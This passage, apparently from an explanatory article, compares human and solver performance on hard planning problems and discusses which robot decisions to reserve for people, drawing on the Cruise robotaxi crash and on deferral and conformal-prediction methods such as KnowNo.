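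However, people are a poor replacement for a solver on this task. An 11% excess adds 33 km to a tour whose optimal length is 300 km, while the Waterloo team's solver proved its tour of 81,998 bars optimal. The 11% figure could also be slightly too low, because Dry and colleagues estimated the shortest tours with a heuristic that may not have found them.

The task also suits human eyesight unusually well. All the distances were straight lines on a flat screen, so linking points that looked close added little distance. Many robot problems aren't like this. Two rooms may share a wall but be a long way apart by the route the robot has to take, or the robot may have to change tools between jobs.

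*Disentangling perceptual and analytical processes in solving Euclidean and non-metric traveling salesperson problems* (Baradaran, VanDrunen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people find short routes when distance on the screen is not a reliable guide. Each map had 50 cities in two colours, and a move between colours counted as twice the distance shown. People's errors ranged from 3% to 32%, a much wider spread than on ordinary maps. Several people visited all the cities of one colour before the other, switching only twice, while one person switched 22 times on average. The conference abstract does not report how many people took part, but the spread suggests that an operator's skill at ordinary maps may not carry over to problems where the map doesn't show the true distances.

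### Hard for a computer, hard for a person

In *Task-independent metrics of computational hardness predict human cognitive performance*, Franco, Doroc and colleagues (2022) found that people do worse on the instances that are hardest for computers, which is evidence against people having a special gift for hard problems. They recruited 23 people for a yes/no version of the travelling salesman problem and 24 others for 3-SAT, which they presented as switches that had to turn on a row of light bulbs. They compared the results with data from their earlier study of the knapsack problem. All the instances were small, and guessing would have been right about half the time.

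Franco and colleagues first compared instances inside and outside each problem's critical region, where computer methods take longest on average and where GPT-4 Turbo did worst on 3-SAT. People also did worse there. Their odds of a correct answer were about eight times higher outside the region for the travelling salesman problem, five times for 3-SAT and four times for the knapsack problem. In the two tasks that let people choose how long to work, they spent more time on instances inside the region and still got more of them wrong.

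The second measure, called instance complexity, describes a single instance. For the travelling salesman problem, it is the difference between the length limit in the question and the length of the shortest tour, divided by the square root of the product of the map's area and the number of cities. Suppose a robot must visit 20 sites in a square 100 km on each side, and the shortest tour is 380 km. If the question is whether a tour of at most 440 km exists, the measure is about 0.13. If the limit is 385 km, it is about 0.01. The question with the smaller value is harder because almost every tour a person tries will be too long.

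| Problem | Size of each instance | Time limit | Correct answers | Differences in accuracy explained by instance complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travelling salesman | 20 cities | 40 seconds | 85% | 74% |
| Knapsack | 6 items | 25 seconds | 83% | 47% |
| 3-SAT | 5 variables | 110 seconds | 87% | 17% |

The last column gives the share of the variance in average accuracy between instances. The figure for 3-SAT may be low because every formula that had a solution received the same score of zero.

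These results are evidence against the common practice of giving the easy instances to a solver and the hard ones to people. People tend to be least reliable on the same instances that are hardest for a solver. Many of the instances on which language models fail, however, are easy for a solver.

People often get close to the optimum without reaching it. In *How Humans Solve Complex Problems*, Murawski and Bossaerts (2016) gave 20 people eight knapsack problems, with two attempts at each and four minutes per attempt. Participants found the best selection in only 37.4% of attempts, but the selections they submitted were worth 97.4% of the best value on average. Filling the knapsack at random would have given 85.3%.

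Participants usually began with the items that offered the most value per unit of weight and then swapped items to improve the total, much as a simple computer heuristic would. They tried about 14 selections per attempt, out of an average of 1,381 that filled the knapsack. They succeeded less often when more items had to be in place before the "best ratio first" rule would complete the optimal selection. *Not so smart?*, a later experiment on stimulant drugs and the knapsack problem, also found that people did worse on instances that were harder by this measure. Its participants solved 50.3% of instances overall.

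A selection worth 97.4% of the best value may be good enough for an operator, but the operator doesn't know how close it is to the best. In Murawski and Bossaerts's experiment, participants who found the optimum appeared not to realise it, and people typically kept searching long after their selections had stopped improving. A solver that reports its optimality gap can avoid both problems.

### How a person can guide the search

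People and solvers can also work on a plan together. Ormerod and Chronicle (1999) mention research from 1971 in which a computer found part of a tour and people completed it. In later systems, the person and the program take turns, a method known as human-guided search.

Suppose a program has planned 20 deliveries for two robots and has stopped finding improvements. The operator sees on the map that the two routes cross several times near the end, so she locks the first 14 deliveries and restarts the search on the last six. There are 5,040 ways to divide six deliveries between two robots and put them in order, compared with about 5.1 × 10^19 for all 20, so the program can test every possibility. She then keeps the result or goes back to the old plan, and chooses another part of the plan to search again. She could also draw a complete plan herself and have the program improve it.

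The operator's choices can make the final plan worse as well as better. If one of the 14 deliveries she fixed should have gone to the other robot, the program can't find the best plan, however long it runs. The unverified limits that language models sometimes add to speed up a search can rule out the best solution in the same way.

*Human-Guided Tabu Search* (Klau, Lesh and colleagues, 2002) tested this kind of guidance in four problem domains. Tabu search improves a plan by small changes and temporarily forbids itself to undo recent ones, which helps it leave a mediocre plan that no single change would improve. The experiments confirmed that human guidance can improve its results. The quality of the program still mattered, because people got better results guiding tabu search than guiding a simpler program that tried every small change exhaustively. *Human-guided search* (Klau, Lesh and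 colleagues, 2009) describes eight applications of the approach, but the experiments date from a time when computers were much slower and solvers were weaker.

Ameri and colleagues ran a more direct test for robots, using underwater missions. Sixteen volunteers planned three missions and tried to improve existing plans for three others. The smallest mission had ten tasks, two vehicles and a four-minute time limit, and the largest had 32 tasks, four vehicles and a ten-minute limit. The goal was to finish the whole mission as early as possible. The program was a genetic algorithm, a heuristic that keeps a collection of plans, changes them at random and retains the better ones. It either worked alone or started from the volunteers' plans.

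The program working alone significantly outperformed the volunteers in five of the six missions. The exception was the revision of a medium-sized plan, where the difference was not significant. Starting the program from human plans made no difference in the two smallest missions, and the improvement in medium-sized planning was not statistically significant. Human plans did help in the largest planning mission and in the medium and large revisions. The biggest reported gain was in the medium revision, where the median mission time fell about 9%, from 54,000 to 49,000 units.

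For the medium planning mission, many volunteers made plans that broke a constraint but still led the program to the best solutions found. Ameri and colleagues suggest that people notice geometric features of a good plan that the program does not represent. If so, a rough sketch could be useful even if it can't be carried out as drawn.

The volunteers may have helped the program simply by giving it many different starting plans. When the program revised a plan alone, it always started from the same one and nearly always got stuck at the same result. A fairer comparison would also have started the program from varied plans made by a quick heuristic. The combined method also used several minutes of human work, but the program alone was given no extra time to compensate. Ameri and colleagues themselves think more computing time would probably remove most of the difference.

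The volunteers could also check at any time how far their plan fell short of the best one found, because the program had spent two hours on each mission before the tests. A real operator planning a new mission would not have this help. On the other hand, none of the volunteers was an experienced mission planner, and an expert might have supplied better starting plans.

These studies suggest that human guidance is most useful when a problem is too large for the available program to solve well in the time allowed, and when its structure is visible on a map. Both conditions can hold in a rescue. But the advantage depends on the program being weak, and the recent heuristic programming contests suggest that it can disappear with a better one.

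### What people change when they override an optimiser

In the experiments above, the problem statement was complete, so people could contribute only by searching for solutions. In a workplace, people can also see the objects that the optimiser represents only as numbers. Sun, Zhang, Hu and Van Mieghem (2022) studied this in warehouses of the Chinese company Alibaba in *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription*. For each order, an algorithm prescribed the box and the sequence in which to pack the items. This is a version of bin packing, an NP-hard problem, and the algorithm was designed mainly to use the volume of the boxes well.

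Workers departed from the instructions for 5.8% of packages. On the whole, these deviations increased packing time and reduced efficiency. Sun and colleagues distinguish two causes. In "information deviations", the worker had information that the algorithm lacked and had a better solution. For example, a worker might see that a coat listed as a rigid block will fold into a smaller box. In "complexity deviations", the worker was unable or unwilling to follow the instructions exactly. For example, a tight arrangement can be feasible but slow to reproduce by hand, so the worker takes a larger box.

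Not every complexity deviation is a mistake. If ten items fit into a box in only one arrangement and the worker needs several minutes to find it, a slightly larger box may be better for the warehouse. The worker has not solved the packing problem better than the algorithm, but the deviation shows that the algorithm's goal should have included the worker's time.

Sun and colleagues then used machine learning to predict which packages workers were likely to move to a larger box, and changed the algorithm to adjust the instructions for those packages in advance. In a large field experiment, they randomly assigned orders to the old or the new algorithm. Among the targeted packages, the share that workers moved to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and average packing time fell by 4.5%.

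Some of the drop in switching is expected, since a worker given a roomier box has less reason to look for another. The shorter packing time is better evidence of a real improvement, although a warehouse must weigh it against the cost of larger boxes. Workers still switched boxes for almost a quarter of the targeted packages, so the new algorithm did not capture all their reasons for switching.

Alibaba gained by looking for patterns in workers' deviations and changing the optimiser to suit them. The experiment gives little support to forbidding all deviations, which would have lost the cases in which workers had better information, or to treating every deviation as expert judgement, which would have accepted many that slowed the work down.

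A robot fleet could use its operators' corrections in the same way. Suppose operators repeatedly reject plans in which two robots pass each other in a narrow corridor. They may know that the robots drift sideways on a worn floor, or they may find such plans hard to follow on a screen. The solver needs a larger minimum distance between robots if they drift, but if the plans are only hard to follow, that change would lengthen every route for no benefit. The corrections alone do not show why the operators rejected the plans, so the operator should record a reason and someone should check it against the robots' actual positions.

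In packing, a poor choice of box wastes seconds or a little cardboard, and the worker sees at once whether the items fit. But an operator who reroutes a robot may not learn whether the original route would have worked. The Alibaba figures are therefore weak evidence of how often overrides are right at a critical decision point.

### Information that only people have

*Decision-Oriented Dialogue for Human-AI Collaboration* (Lin, Tomlin and colleagues, 2023) shows how to separate what a person knows from what a computer can work out. In its travel-planning task, an assistant has a database of places with their prices and locations, and a user has preferences and a budget. The value of visiting a place is a weighted sum of its features, with the features taken from the database and the weights from the user's preferences. Once the features and weights are known, finding the best itinerary is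 a standard optimisation problem for a solver.

The same separation works for a rescue robot. Suppose room A has a 60% chance of holding a survivor and a 30% chance of destroying the robot, while room B has a 30% chance of holding a survivor and a 5% chance of destroying the robot. If the operator considers losing the robot as bad as finding a survivor is good, A scores 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30 and B scores 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25, so the robot should enter A. If losing the robot is twice as bad, because it is the only one and other rooms still need to be searched, A scores 0 and B scores 0.20, so the robot should enter B. The right weight for losing the robot depends on what the rescue service values and on facts about the rest of the operation.

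People often cannot state such weights as numbers. Lin and colleagues therefore gave users only rough descriptions, such as a strong or mild preference, and showed them a score for each proposed itinerary to mimic how people know what they think of a plan once they see it. When two people did the tasks together, they exchanged 13 messages over eight minutes on average. The study's formal goal is to maximize the value of the final plan minus a penalty for the messages needed to reach it. A rescue team that cannot spare eight minutes would have to settle most of its preferences before the mission.

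People also know about constraints that nobody has put into a form a computer can read. An operator may have heard from a firefighter that a stairwell is unsafe, or know that a family has asked for a room to be left undisturbed. Lin and colleagues used artificial preferences and data, so their study does not show how often such knowledge changes real plans, but the warehouse experiment shows that at least some of it does.

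How the operator passes on this knowledge affects the quality of the plan. An operator who learns that the stairwell is unsafe could redraw the robot's route by hand, but a hand-drawn route through many sites is likely to be several per cent longer than necessary, and could be much worse on a map with hidden costs. If the operator instead marks the stairwell as closed and reruns the solver, the new plan accounts for the closure and the solver still does the search.

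## Which robot decisions are kept for people, and why

A robot system can reserve five kinds of decision for people: setting goals and priorities, adding or relaxing constraints, approving a plan, resolving an exception, and authorising or stopping an irreversible act. An operator who marks a stairwell as closed, for example, adds one constraint and leaves thousands of other decisions to the solver. Reserving a decision can be justified even if the machine plans perfectly, because people may disagree about what matters, the model may lack a relevant fact, a mistake may do irreversible harm, or someone may have to answer for the outcome. Computational difficulty is rarely a good reason by itself to reserve a decision for people.

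### Five decisions in an earthquake search

Suppose an earthquake has damaged a building with 40 rooms, and a rescue service sends in four robots with cameras and microphones. An operator outside follows them over a radio link, and an incident commander runs the rescue. A solver assigns the rooms to the robots and sets the order in which each robot visits its rooms, which is an NP-hard problem. The figures are invented.

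The commander starts by setting priorities. Most of the missing people lived in the east wing. If all four robots start there, the system predicts that they will find six survivors in three hours but have only a 10% chance of reaching anyone trapped in the west wing within the first hour. If two robots start in the west wing instead, that chance rises to 60% and the expected number of survivors found falls to five. The solver can compute both plans and many compromises between them, but the commander decides whether one more expected survivor justifies leaving the west wing until later. Some people would save as many as possible, while others would give everyone a similar chance of rescue.

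If the commander does not answer, two robots can set off for the east wing immediately, because both plans send them there. The other two robots need a default, which the rescue service could choose before any earthquake, when there is time to debate it.

People also decide which constraints to relax or add. Every robot must return with at least 20% of its battery, and the solver calculates that the team can search only 34 rooms under this rule. With a 10% reserve, it could search all 40. People set the reserve and can relax it, unlike the battery's capacity, so the commander decides whether six more rooms are worth a higher risk of losing a robot. If a resident reports gas cylinders in the basement, the operator can add a constraint that keeps the robots out, which the solver could not do without that information.

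If nobody answers the question about the battery, the system should keep the 20% reserve and search 34 rooms, because treating silence as permission to relax a safety rule would be dangerous. But the system can apply a new restriction as soon as the operator enters it, since avoiding the basement by mistake wastes some search time and the operator can reopen the basement later.

Approving the finished plan is the least useful of the five decisions. Suppose the commander accepts the lower reserve, and the solver returns a 200-minute plan for 40 rooms with an optimality gap of 5%. That plan is at most about ten minutes longer than the best one. The operator cannot get a better guarantee by looking at the routes, and the volunteers who planned underwater missions mostly did worse than the program. The operator may still notice that something is missing from the plan, such as a wall that has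 fallen since the last survey, and approval makes a named person responsible for sending the robots in. But people can also get both benefits earlier, when they set the goals and constraints.

If four robots each take 20 minutes to search a room, a ten-minute wait for approval uses up as much robot time as searching two rooms. If nobody answers, the robots could start with the open rooms on the ground floor, which they can leave at any time, and stay out of the rest.

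During the search, software can handle many exceptions without a person, such as giving a robot's remaining rooms to another robot when its battery runs low. But when a robot reaches a door that will not open and its microphone picks up tapping, the sound could come from a survivor or a loose pipe, and a neighbour may be able to tell the operator whether anyone was at home. The system can send the operator the recording, a picture and a new plan for each option, such as trying again, calling a stronger robot or moving on. If nobody answers, the robot should move on and record the room as unsearched, so that a later team does not assume it is empty.

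A robot could reach a survivor behind a wall sooner by pulling out a beam, but this might bring down the ceiling. The system gives the commander images, an estimate of the load on the beam and the time a detour would take. The commander decides whether to take the risk, because the harm would be irreversible and someone must be accountable for it. If nobody replies, the robot leaves the beam in place.

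The commander also needs a way to stop the robot once it has started. Cutting the power halfway through could drop the beam, so the designers have to specify what "stop" means for each kind of action. For the beam, it might mean holding it still, and the operator would need to know how long the motors can hold it.

### What a perfect solver would change

One way to test whether computational difficulty justifies keeping these decisions for people is to imagine a solver that instantly finds the best plan for any problem stated mathematically. If difficulty were the main reason to involve a person, most of these decisions would no longer need one once such a solver existed.

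| Decision | Main reasons to reserve it | Effect of a perfect solver |
|---|---|---|
| Setting priorities | Disputed values | None, since the solver needs the priorities first |
| Adding a constraint | Missing facts | None |
| Relaxing a constraint | Disputed values, someone answerable | Fewer requests, because better plans fit more rooms into the same limits |
| Approving a plan | Missing facts, someone answerable | No need to judge whether the route is short enough |
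| Resolving an exception | Missing facts | No requests caused by a solver that runs out of time |
| Authorising an irreversible act | Irreversible harm, someone answerable | None, unless a better plan avoids the act |

A perfect solver would reduce the number of requests but would not remove any of the five places. The number of options is also a poor guide to whether a decision needs a person. Nobody needs to choose among the roughly 8 × 10^47 ways to put 40 rooms in order, but the robot at the beam needs a person because its decision could kill someone, even though it has only two options.

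Computational difficulty matters when the solver runs out of time and has only a poor plan. The operator can then guide the search or decide whether to let it continue. But the system can often make the second decision itself with a simple rule, stopping once further waiting is likely to do more harm than good. The operator can do better than this rule only if they know something it leaves out, such as that the last ambulance is about to leave.

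### Three designs

Existing designs differ in which decisions they leave to people. A commentary in Observer describes security robots that observe while people decide how to respond. Robot dogs from the American company Boston Dynamics patrol data centres in the United States, and a police robot in Dubai moves through crowds at an entertainment complex and sends video to a control centre. Police in Nottinghamshire, England, are testing a robot dog in armed sieges and hostage scenarios. The robot enters first to assess conditions, and officers make every decision about force.

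The commentary gives the example of a patrol robot that finds someone lying on the pavement at 3 a.m. The person could be drunk, unconscious or the victim of an assault, and the picture may look the same in each case. Because facts are missing and a wrong response could harm someone, the commentary argues that accountable people must make the final judgement. Its reasons for involving people do not include computational hardness, although planning a patrol past every row of servers may well be NP-hard. They do include language models' lack of a grounded understanding of the physical world, but that reason could stop applying as the models improve.

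These robots make some decisions of their own, so the commentary exaggerates when it says they make none. The Dubai robot moves by itself, and any robot that looks for anomalies has to choose which ones to report. If the software ignores an intruder, nobody gets the chance to decide what to do. If it raises an alarm and nobody answers, nothing happens, which spares an innocent passer-by but leaves the victim of an assault without help. The commentary's claim that robots observe and people decide wherever these systems operate is also doubtful, since its own examples include a robot that directs traffic in Wuhu, China.

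*HMCF* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Human-in-the-loop Multi-Robot Collaboration Framework" that involves a person mainly in exceptional cases. Disaster response is one of its intended uses. One language model divides a job among several robots. Each robot has its own language-model agent, which checks whether the robot can do its part and reports problems such as a low battery or unsuitable ground. The first model then reassigns the work. A person can send instructions to one robot or all of them at any time.

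In the simulated tests, the human supervisor had a narrower role. The supervisor described the task at the start and could answer "yes" or "no" once if a robot's agent disagreed with the model that assigned the work. The tests covered ten household and workplace tasks in each of five settings, and the researchers ran each task ten times.

| Version of HMCF | Tasks completed | Average number of steps |
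|---|---|---|
| With the supervisor and the robots' own checks | 92.4% | 15.0 |
| Without the supervisor | 88.2% | 17.0 |
| Without the supervisor or the checks | 76.6% | 24.2 |

The supervisor raised the success rate by 4.2 percentage points, compared with 11.6 for the automatic checks. The supervisor was a robotics expert who knew the simulation and gave only correct answers, so a less reliable person would probably have added less. The supervisor also did not help more on harder tasks. Li and colleagues ranked the garden as the hardest setting because its tasks needed the most steps, but the robots succeeded there 95% of the time with or without the supervisor.

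A test with real robots shows how few exceptions may need a person. Two wheeled robots and a robot dog searched a laboratory for apples. When an obstacle blocked the small rover, the system sent the larger one instead and gave the small rover another area. It asked the supervisor for physical help, not a decision, and only because none of the robots could reach the apples.

Erdogan, Contreras and colleagues (2025), in *Intent-Driven LLM Ensemble Planning for Flexible Multi-Robot Disassembly*, give the operator more control over the plan. Their system uses two robot arms to take apart components of electric-car batteries. The operator can write out the full order of removal, name some of the steps or give only a goal, and a language model fills in the rest. For example, it adds steps to remove the screws that hold down a battery cell before the step that removes the cell. The operator reviews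 the list before the arms start, and can interrupt them at any time with a new instruction.

The most accurate version generates six candidate lists, uses the language model again to choose a valid one, and then runs an ordinary program that deletes any object missing from the camera data. It produced a fully correct list for 82.4% of requests, compared with 76.1% for a single run of the model. More than one list in six was still wrong, so there is good reason for a person to check them. But the order of removal follows from simple rules, such as taking out the screws first, so the errors come from an unreliable planner rather than from NP-hardness, and a better planner would make approval less important.

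In a pilot, seven volunteers who had never controlled a robot gave the system 14 instructions. All 14 resulting lists matched what the volunteers wanted, so the pilot does not show whether they would have caught a wrong one. The volunteers took 198 seconds on average to start the arms with a correct plan. An expert who entered three items by hand took about 300 seconds, but Erdogan and colleagues caution that this was not a controlled comparison.

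If the battery system's operator does not answer, the arms do not start, and the delay usually does little harm. The same design would be less suitable for a rescue, where a three-minute delay before every plan could lead to deaths.

### The Cruise accident

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman who was crossing the street against the signal and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi that belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped. Without any human input, it then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres).

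Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes. It filed Exponent's analysis with California's utilities regulator, along with a law firm's report on the company's conduct (Cruise, 2024). In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, the safety researcher Koopman (2024) compared the two documents and added the time Cruise's remote staff connected to the car.

| Seconds from the taxi's impact | Event |
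|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the woman |
| −0.78 | She lands in the taxi's lane |
| −0.25 | The taxi's software orders braking and steering |
| 0 | The taxi hits her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h) |
| 1.78 | The taxi stops |
| 1.83 | The taxi moves off again |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect to the taxi |
| 5.8 | A fault in the wheel readings makes the software order a stop |
| 8.8 | The taxi comes to rest |

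After a collision, the software chose a response based on the kind of object, the place of impact and the likely severity. It could make an emergency stop and stay there, or pull over out of traffic. It used tracking data from just before the collision to find the place of impact. At that moment, the woman was so low and close to the car that the laser sensors could detect only her raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane. The software recorded a side impact instead of a frontal one and chose to pull over.

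An error in the map contributed too. The taxi was already in the outermost lane, where it could have stayed even under the rule for side impacts. But the map had the wrong label for the edge of the lane, so the software kept looking for a place to stop.

The software had only a few responses to choose from, and the choice would have been easy with the woman's correct position, so NP-hardness played no part in this decision. A perfect solver given the same wrong position and the same map would also have pulled over. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected her legs only briefly and did not identify or track them.

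### Whether a person could have decided in time

Nobody could have approved the emergency braking in time. According to research that Exponent cites, drivers take 1.1 to 1.6 seconds to respond to a hazard they expect, and 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected one at night. The car would have needed at least another 1.1 seconds to brake, but the woman landed in its lane 0.78 seconds before the impact. Exponent calculated that the software could have avoided her completely only by braking the moment she landed, but it braked about half a second later.

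Koopman argues that the software should have been more cautious earlier. It had tracked the woman as she stopped in the next lane, and the taxi's cameras recorded the Nissan hitting her, yet the taxi did not slow down. An attentive driver might have slowed down. Exponent, however, concludes that a reasonable driver would probably still have hit her.

The decision to pull over, by contrast, could have waited for a person, because nothing required the taxi to move again so soon. It stood still for only 0.05 seconds, too short a time for anyone to decide anything, and was already moving when the remote staff in Arizona connected. If it had waited, the staff could have looked at the side camera or listened to people in the street. Rescuers arrived about eight minutes after the crash and used the car's communication link to ask the staff to keep it still. Koopman recommends a brief wait for remote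 assistance after a collision, even if the car blocks traffic.

It is less certain that the remote staff would have made the right choice. According to notes from a Cruise meeting the next morning, included in the law firm's report, the staff had described the accident as a "minor collision". Waiting would have kept the woman from being dragged only if the staff had kept the car still, or if the car had stayed put until someone clearly ordered it to move.

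Once the taxi was moving, a person could have done little to limit the harm. If the staff connected five seconds after the impact, they had less than four seconds to understand the delayed video and act before the car came to rest. The automatic stop did more. The woman's body interfered with the wheels, and the software responded to the unusual readings by stopping the car, without recognising that she was there. Without that stop, the taxi could have continued for up to 100 feet (30 metres).

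The company fixed the fault with a new automatic response. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), which covered 950 driving systems, the updated software would have kept the taxi still after this collision. NHTSA (2023), the US road-safety regulator, says moving further after a crash can increase the risk of injury or cause another crash.

Cruise estimated that the fault could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven just over five million miles in total. Even at the higher rate, the company would have expected only about 0.5 such collisions over that distance, so a clean record would have been weak evidence that pulling over was safe.

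Koopman advises readers to assume that both of the company's reports present Cruise as favourably as possible, and some of Exponent's analysis is blacked out. The times in the table come mostly from the car's own recordings and are fairly reliable. Exponent's view of what a reasonable driver could have done is more open to dispute.

### When waiting is the greater danger

Pulling over after a collision was meant to make people safer. A car that stops in traffic can cause another crash or block an ambulance, and Cruise had already faced criticism for taxis that blocked streets and emergency crews. Koopman suggests that this criticism may have encouraged the company to make its cars move quickly after a collision. A rule that robots must always stop and wait for a person would bring back these dangers.

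A robot has to make some decisions itself because a person could not answer in time. Suppose an aftershock begins while a search robot is on a damaged staircase. If the operator needs two seconds to react and the radio link adds half a second in each direction, the answer arrives after three seconds, when the stairs may already have collapsed. The robot should retreat without asking. If the retreat was unnecessary, the operator can send it back.

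An act that is both urgent and irreversible is harder. Suppose a survivor is trapped in a room that is filling with water, and the robot can force the door. Forcing it carries a 5% risk of bringing debris down on the survivor, which an operator who sees the images could reduce to 1% by choosing a safer place to push. If each minute of waiting adds a 2% risk of drowning, waiting one minute for an answer lowers the total risk, waiting two minutes leaves it unchanged, and waiting five minutes raises it. Because the operator's response time is unknown, the robot needs a rule for when to ask and how long to wait.

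The radio link may also fail, especially under rubble. Li and colleagues acknowledge that HMCF assumes continuous, stable communication, and leave fallback strategies for poor connections to future work. In the earthquake search, if all four robots lose contact and stop for half an hour, they lose the time they need to search six rooms, which endangers anyone trapped there.

Even with a good link, the operator may have too much to do. If 20 robots each send a request every ten minutes and each request takes a minute to answer, two minutes of work arrive every minute. At least half the requests will go unanswered, and a question about a beam may wait behind routine approvals. Reserving fewer decisions for people would give the operator more time for the important ones.

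The commander can deal with some of these problems by giving instructions in advance. Before the robots enter, the commander could allow them to keep searching open rooms if they lose contact, require them to return to a place with a signal every 30 minutes, and forbid them to move any beams. The commander is still responsible for what the robots do under these instructions, even when they have no radio link.

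Advance permission works only as well as people can foresee the situation. Cruise's engineers had also decided in advance when a taxi should pull over, but their rule depended on the software correctly locating the impact. Koopman proposes a stricter rule, under which a car should not move after a collision until the position of every nearby pedestrian is clear, including anyone who might be underneath. A search robot could follow a similar rule before it moves debris. If it has lost contact and cannot tell whether someone is under the rubble, it should leave the rubble alone and search elsewhere, unless the delay is likely to kill the person.

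## When a robot should hand a decision to a person

A search robot in contact with its operator could ask about every decision, but each question takes time, and the operator may also choose wrongly. Handing a particular decision to a person, called deferral, makes sense when it prevents more loss than it causes.

### The deferral rule

Let p be the machine's error rate on cases like the one at hand, and q the person's error rate on the same cases. L is the loss from an error, and c is the cost of asking, including the delay. If the machine decides alone, its expected loss is p × L. If it asks, it pays c every time and still faces an expected loss of q × L from the person's errors. It should therefore defer when

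p × L > c + q × L.

Suppose a robot has to judge whether a floor will hold its weight, and it is wrong 8% of the time. An error carries a penalty of 1,000 points, and asking the operator carries a penalty of 20. If the operator is wrong 3% of the time, the average penalty is 80 for deciding alone and 20 + 30 = 50 for asking, so the robot should ask. If the operator is wrong 7% of the time, the average penalty for asking is 20 + 70 = 90, so the robot should decide alone, even though the operator is still slightly better at judging floors.

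Rearranged, the rule is p − q > c/L. In this example, the operator's error rate, q, must be more than two percentage points below the machine's, p. NP-hardness matters only through its effect on p and q. If q is as high as p, the robot should not ask, even when p is high.

Whether a robot should ask also depends on the cost of an error. With c = 20 and q = 0.03, if an error would cost 100, the robot should ask only when its own error rate is above 23%. The threshold falls to 5% for an error that costs 1,000 and to 3.2% for one that costs 10,000. A robot that used a single confidence threshold for all its decisions would therefore ask too often about parcels or too rarely about beams. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) likewise recommends calibrating separately for decisions with different failure costs.

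The rule also covers decisions about values, if an "error" means a plan the commander would have rejected. In a choice between the east wing and an even search, the machine can only guess what the commander would prefer, so p may be high. The commander's own considered choice sets the standard, so q is close to zero. But the rule doesn't account for responsibility. A rescue service may want a named person to authorise removing a beam even if the software makes fewer mistakes.

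### Estimating the machine's error rate

The average error rate is a poor guide to a single decision. A robot that is wrong in 2% of cases overall may be wrong in 20% of cases when dust covers its camera. To apply the rule, the robot needs a signal that separates the risky cases from the rest.

The simplest signal for when to hand a decision to a person is the probability that a language model assigns to its own answer. This number is often far too high. In *CoFineLLM*, Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025) asked a small language model to steer an agent through a grid, one move at a time. Before they trained it for the task, the model gave a high probability to a wrong move in every test question.

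Another sign that a robot should hand over a decision is that its model gives different answers to the same question. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, ran a language model 20 times with different examples in its instructions and counted how often it chose each option. This worked fairly well but needed 20 times as much computing. In some scenarios, the model didn't choose the correct option in any of the 20 runs, so agreement can also mean the model keeps making the same mistake.

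### Conformal prediction

Ren and colleagues' system, KnowNo, uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a model's unreliable confidence into a set of answers with a known chance of containing the right one. Suppose a user tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter. A language model writes four possible next steps, and the system adds a fifth, "an option not listed here". The model then gives each option a probability.

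The system needs a cut-off for these probabilities. Ren and colleagues collected 400 practice scenarios, marked the correct option in each and recorded the probability the model gave it. For a success rate of 85%, the basic method ranks the 400 probabilities from highest to lowest and takes the 341st as the cut-off. If a new scenario comes from the same source, the probability of its correct option is equally likely to take any of the 401 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it reaches the cut-off is therefore at least 341/401, or just over 85%. KnowNo uses a slightly stricter cut-off, because the 400 scenarios might happen to be unusually easy.

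The robot keeps every option whose probability reaches the cut-off. If only one remains, the robot carries it out, and if several remain, it asks the person to choose. With a cut-off of 0.2, the robot would ask if the plastic bowl had a probability of 0.55 and the metal one 0.35. For tasks with several steps, the calibration uses the lowest probability the model gave to any correct step in the sequence, so the guarantee covers the whole plan.

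The guarantee holds even with a weak model, because a weaker model leaves more options above the cut-off and the robot then asks for help more often. In a test of kitchen tasks with a target of 85%, KnowNo's plans met the target with both models tried, and it asked for help in 67% of cases with Google's PaLM 2 and in 86% with GPT-3.5.

However, the guarantee does depend on several other assumptions:

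- New scenarios come from the same source as the practice scenarios.
- The person always answers correctly, which means that q is zero.
- The text given to the model describes the scene correctly.
- The robot can carry out any step it chooses.

The last assumption failed in the kitchen. With PaLM 2, the plan was right in 87% of cases, but the robot completed the task in only 76%. The first assumption is also doubtful for long missions, because each action changes what the robot encounters next. KnowNo allows for this within a task, but a building after an aftershock may not resemble any of the practice scenarios.

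The guarantee is also an average over all scenarios. A robot could meet an 85% target while succeeding at 94% of its common tasks and only 4% of a rare kind that makes up a tenth of its work. If the rare tasks are the dangerous ones, the average won't show how often the robot fails at them.

In KnowNo's multi-step test, a robot arm sorted toy food by a user's preferences. It completed 74% of trials with help, close to the target of 75%, and 38% without help. But it asked for help at 58% of steps and in 92% of trials. KnowNo sets a target success rate, which determines how often the robot asks, whereas the deferral rule weighs the benefit of each question against the burden of asking it.

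Most of these questions were about what the user intended, and they were easy to answer because the person knew which bowl they meant. The results support asking people about preferences and missing facts, but do not show that people can help with a hard search.

### Newer systems that decide when to ask

A robot asks more questions when its target success rate is higher. In *CoFineLLM*, Wang and colleagues measured this for a model trained in the ordinary way and for one also trained to leave fewer options above the cut-off.

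| Target success rate | Steps with a question, ordinary training | Steps with a question, new training | Missions without any question, ordinary training | Missions without any question, new training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 3.7% | 1.0% | 76.3% | 92.2% |
| 90% | 7.2% | 4.4% | 60.0% | 70.3% |
| 95% | 12.7% | 9.7% | 41.2% | 49.8% |
| 96% | 14.4% | 13.3% | 37.8% | 38.3% |

Better training reduces the number of questions, but the advantage almost disappears at the strictest target. Even a low rate of questions per step adds up over a mission, and with a 96% target, more than 60% of missions included at least one question. Some of these questions were probably unnecessary, since actual success rates with help were between 96% and 99% at every target.

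A robot may need a person to clarify an instruction or to take over a task it cannot do. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) describes a system that distinguishes these cases. The system generates ten possible movements, predicts the outcome of each and describes it in words. A vision-language model, which processes both images and text, then compares these descriptions with the instruction. If several outcomes remain plausible after calibration, the robot asks what the user wants. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to take control of the arm.

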